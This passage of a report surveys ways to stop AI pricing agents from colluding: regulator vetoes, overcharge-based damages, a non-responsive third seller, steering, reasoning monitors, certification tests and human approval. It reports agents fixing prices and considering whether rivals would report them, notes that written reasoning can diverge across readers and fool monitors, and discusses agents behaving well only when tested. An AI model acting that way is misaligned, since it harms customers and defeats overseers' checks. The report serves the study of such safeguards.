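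A regulator could also step in before a price takes effect. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tried three versions of this on three models: recording prices without acting on them, asking the agent to revise its price once, and vetoing the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and the request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under every version and learned to charge just under the regulator's limit. A limit set too high could therefore do harm by giving every firm the same price to aim for.

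### Damages that grow with the overcharge

Garra tested a penalty that depends on how much customers overpay and for how long. The penalty follows Joseph Harrington's theory of how cartels set prices when they risk being caught. A fixed fine is the same at any price, so a cartel willing to risk it may as well charge as much as it would without the fine. Damages that grow with the overcharge give the cartel a reason to charge less.

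In each period, the program subtracts a penalty from each firm's profit:

penalty = chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection depends on an overpricing index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

chance = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average index over 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (latest rise in the index)

Either of the last two terms counts as zero if it would be negative, so the program largely ignores small or brief overpricing. The accumulated overcharge is

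0.9 × last period's total + 0.15 × (firm's price − competitive price) × units sold

A firm that overcharges for many periods therefore builds up a larger total, and the total shrinks by a tenth each period once the firm stops.

Under the profit wording, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, and the number of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from all seven to three. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their profit after the penalty. Garra searched the agents' notes for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that they had worked out what was happening.

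An agent that did work it out could still profit from collusion. The table, calculated from Garra's formula, shows what each firm would earn per 100 potential customers if both held the same price for a long time.

| Price | Profit before penalty | Chance of detection | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 2% | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 17% | 2.0 | 26.9 |
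| 1.80 | 32.7 | 44% | 8.8 | 23.9 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 66% | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The monopoly price becomes a bad choice, but the most profitable shared price is about 1.65, where each firm still earns 21% more than under competition. Garra chose the numbers in the formula to be reasonable rather than optimal, and a regulator could raise the damages to eliminate this extra profit.

A real regulator would find the formula hard to apply because it requires every firm's prices and sales, as well as the competitive and monopoly prices, which depend on costs and on how customers respond to prices. Mistakes could penalize firms that were competing honestly. If the cost of a unit rose from 1.00 to 1.20, the competitive price would rise to 1.65, and a regulator still using the old figure of 1.47 would take about 10% of these firms' profits.

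Garra also subtracts the expected penalty in every period, which gives agents steady feedback. Real damages arrive rarely and often years later. An agent that learns only from its recent profits would see no penalty until then, so the firm would have to tell it about the risk. This again raises the problem of how well a model responds to a warning.

### A seller that does not follow

In Garra's most effective trial, the two agents faced a third seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period, whatever the others charged. Its presence lowers the competitive price for the two agents to 1.39. The agents charged even less, averaging 1.33 under the profit wording and 1.29 under the undercutting wording, and all 14 runs ended below 1.39.

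A third seller doesn't always have this effect. Three patient language models charged the three-firm monopoly price when Keppo and colleagues put them in one market. Garra's random seller could not join a cartel because it never responded to the other sellers. It also reduced what the two agents could gain from collusion. Even if they coordinated perfectly, their most profitable price would be 1.56, compared with 1.93 without the third seller.

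Such a seller would not necessarily lose public money. If the agents charge 1.33 and the third seller averages 1.47, the demand formula implies that the third seller serves about a fifth of potential customers at a healthy margin. A city could run a shop like this, or a regulator could make it easier for an independent one to open. But the agents charged less than was best for them, and if real firms did that for long, one might close, leaving customers with two sellers again.

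Regulators could also limit what agents see of rivals' prices or encourage firms to buy their agents from different vendors, since Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between agents weaken coordination.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) looks for further safeguards among the tools that authorities use against human cartels. One is leniency, which waives or reduces the penalty for a cartel member that reports the others. It seems well suited to agents that consider the risk of getting caught. For example, before agreeing to fix prices in a vending test, Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it. None of the trials described here tested leniency, and an agent might abuse it by proposing a cartel and then reporting whoever accepted.

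### Changing the model and reading its reasoning

A developer can also change a model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. Riemer and colleagues compared the small DeepSeek model's activity at moments that led towards collusion with its activity at moments that led towards competition, then shifted it in one direction or the other while the model reasoned. Steering towards competition lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.49 and the profit index from 0.44 to 0.01, closer to the competitive outcome than any prompt had brought that model. Steering towards collusion made the agents more collusive than explicitly instructing them to collude did.

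The method worked on several other open models, though not equally well. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, profits fell to the competitive level, but prices averaged 1.57, which was still above it. When a unit cost 10 instead of 1, steering clearly affected profits, but its effect on prices could have been due to chance. When only one of three firms used a steered agent, the effects on both prices and profits could have been due to chance. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't steer it this way, so the developer would have to do it.

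Riemer and colleagues also asked seven language models to read the agents' reasoning and judge whether the agents were colluding. Across all seven, the ratings did not reliably track the change in behaviour. This is a serious problem for safeguards that rely on reading an agent's reasoning. However, the researchers had altered the model artificially, which may leave fewer traces than collusion the model arrives at by reasoning. When the researchers openly told agents to collude, one judge's average rating rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10.

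Lee and Park reached a similar conclusion without altering any model. They compared nine models' written explanations of their prices with the patterns in those prices. With three firms, GPT-5 gave the most accurate explanation, yet its prices were above the competitive level, so honest reasoning does not guarantee competition. The most collusive model's explanation was less accurate, but it openly described an intention to cooperate, which a monitor looking for that intention would have caught.

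An agent may also write different things for different readers. Anto and Vazquez compared agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form that required them to disclose their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three was reliable. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore uncover collusion, but finding no sign of collusion there is weak evidence that none occurred.

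### Testing agents before they set prices

Riemer and colleagues conclude that AI agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove, but AI agents may sustain it easily. If neither the owner's prompt nor the agent's reasoning reliably reveals collusion, a regulator has to judge the agent by the prices it sets.

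Under the proposal, examiners would keep the test secret and change it often so that developers can't train models to pass it. An agent would face copies of itself as well as rivals known to compete or collude, and would have to price sensibly near the competitive level. Low profits alone would not be enough to pass, because an agent that charges far too much can also earn little. The certificate would cover one prompt template, and changing the prompt or retraining the model would void it.

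The template rule addresses the objection that a small change in wording can change prices, but it makes the certificate so narrow that a shop would need a new one after adding a line about its summer sale. Models also change quickly. A developer may have replaced an agent by the time it passes, and the new version may be much more or less likely to collude.

Showing that an agent rarely colludes takes about 60 runs per setting, so testing it against five kinds of rival in three versions of the market would take 900 runs. These would be cheap in a simple pricing market, where Garra's entire study cost about $100. In a simulation of a whole business, they would cost about $94,000, based on Andon Labs' costs for GPT-6 Sol. A large developer could easily afford that for each model, but a corner shop could not for each prompt.

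An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and compete only during the test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions during official tests. They suggest that examiners check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, and steer it to act as though it were in real use. For most commercial models, examiners would need the developer's cooperation to do this.

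The proposed test would also miss some explicit collusion, because it measures only prices and profits. The agents in Andon Labs' July round might have passed it, because their $2.15 agreement collapsed almost at once. Examiners would also need to send agents cartel invitations by email.

Certification seems most workable for specialised pricing tools, whose makers control the prompt and sell the same product to many firms. For general-purpose agents, a milder requirement may be more realistic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls for testing how agents interact, including whether they collude, and monitoring them continuously after release. Riemer and colleagues add that agents steered towards competition could leave customers better off than they are today, because tacit collusion is already widespread.

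### Having a person approve prices

An owner can also limit the agent's independence by having a person check its prices. Some large firms already do this. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price most products at Zalando, a European online retailer, while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, participants ran competing firms and could use an algorithm that had learned to collude. Some could hand it control at the start of each game, while others received recommendations that they could override. Prices were lower in both groups than among participants who set every price themselves. This suggests that an algorithm that colludes with similar algorithms may not do so when people decide how to use it. But the first group could not override the algorithm, so the result does not show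 that human approval lowered prices.

Having a manager approve prices takes time and can make pricing worse. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied hotel managers who receive price recommendations from an algorithm. The managers struggled to adjust room prices because there were so many recommendations, according to the University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*. In the researchers' model, an adviser has a reason to distort its advice if it expects the manager to act only some of the time, and this distortion leads to worse prices.

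The manager may not want to stop collusion either, since high prices look good to someone judged on profit. Even a willing manager could not recognise collusion from a single price and would need to see how the agent responds to rivals over time.

Human checks also slow down pricing, which can hinder collusion but can also raise prices. If every firm waits for a person to check its prices, retaliation comes later, which makes collusion harder to sustain. But if only one firm waits while its rival reprices every hour, both may charge more without colluding, like the online retailers that Brown and MacKay studied.
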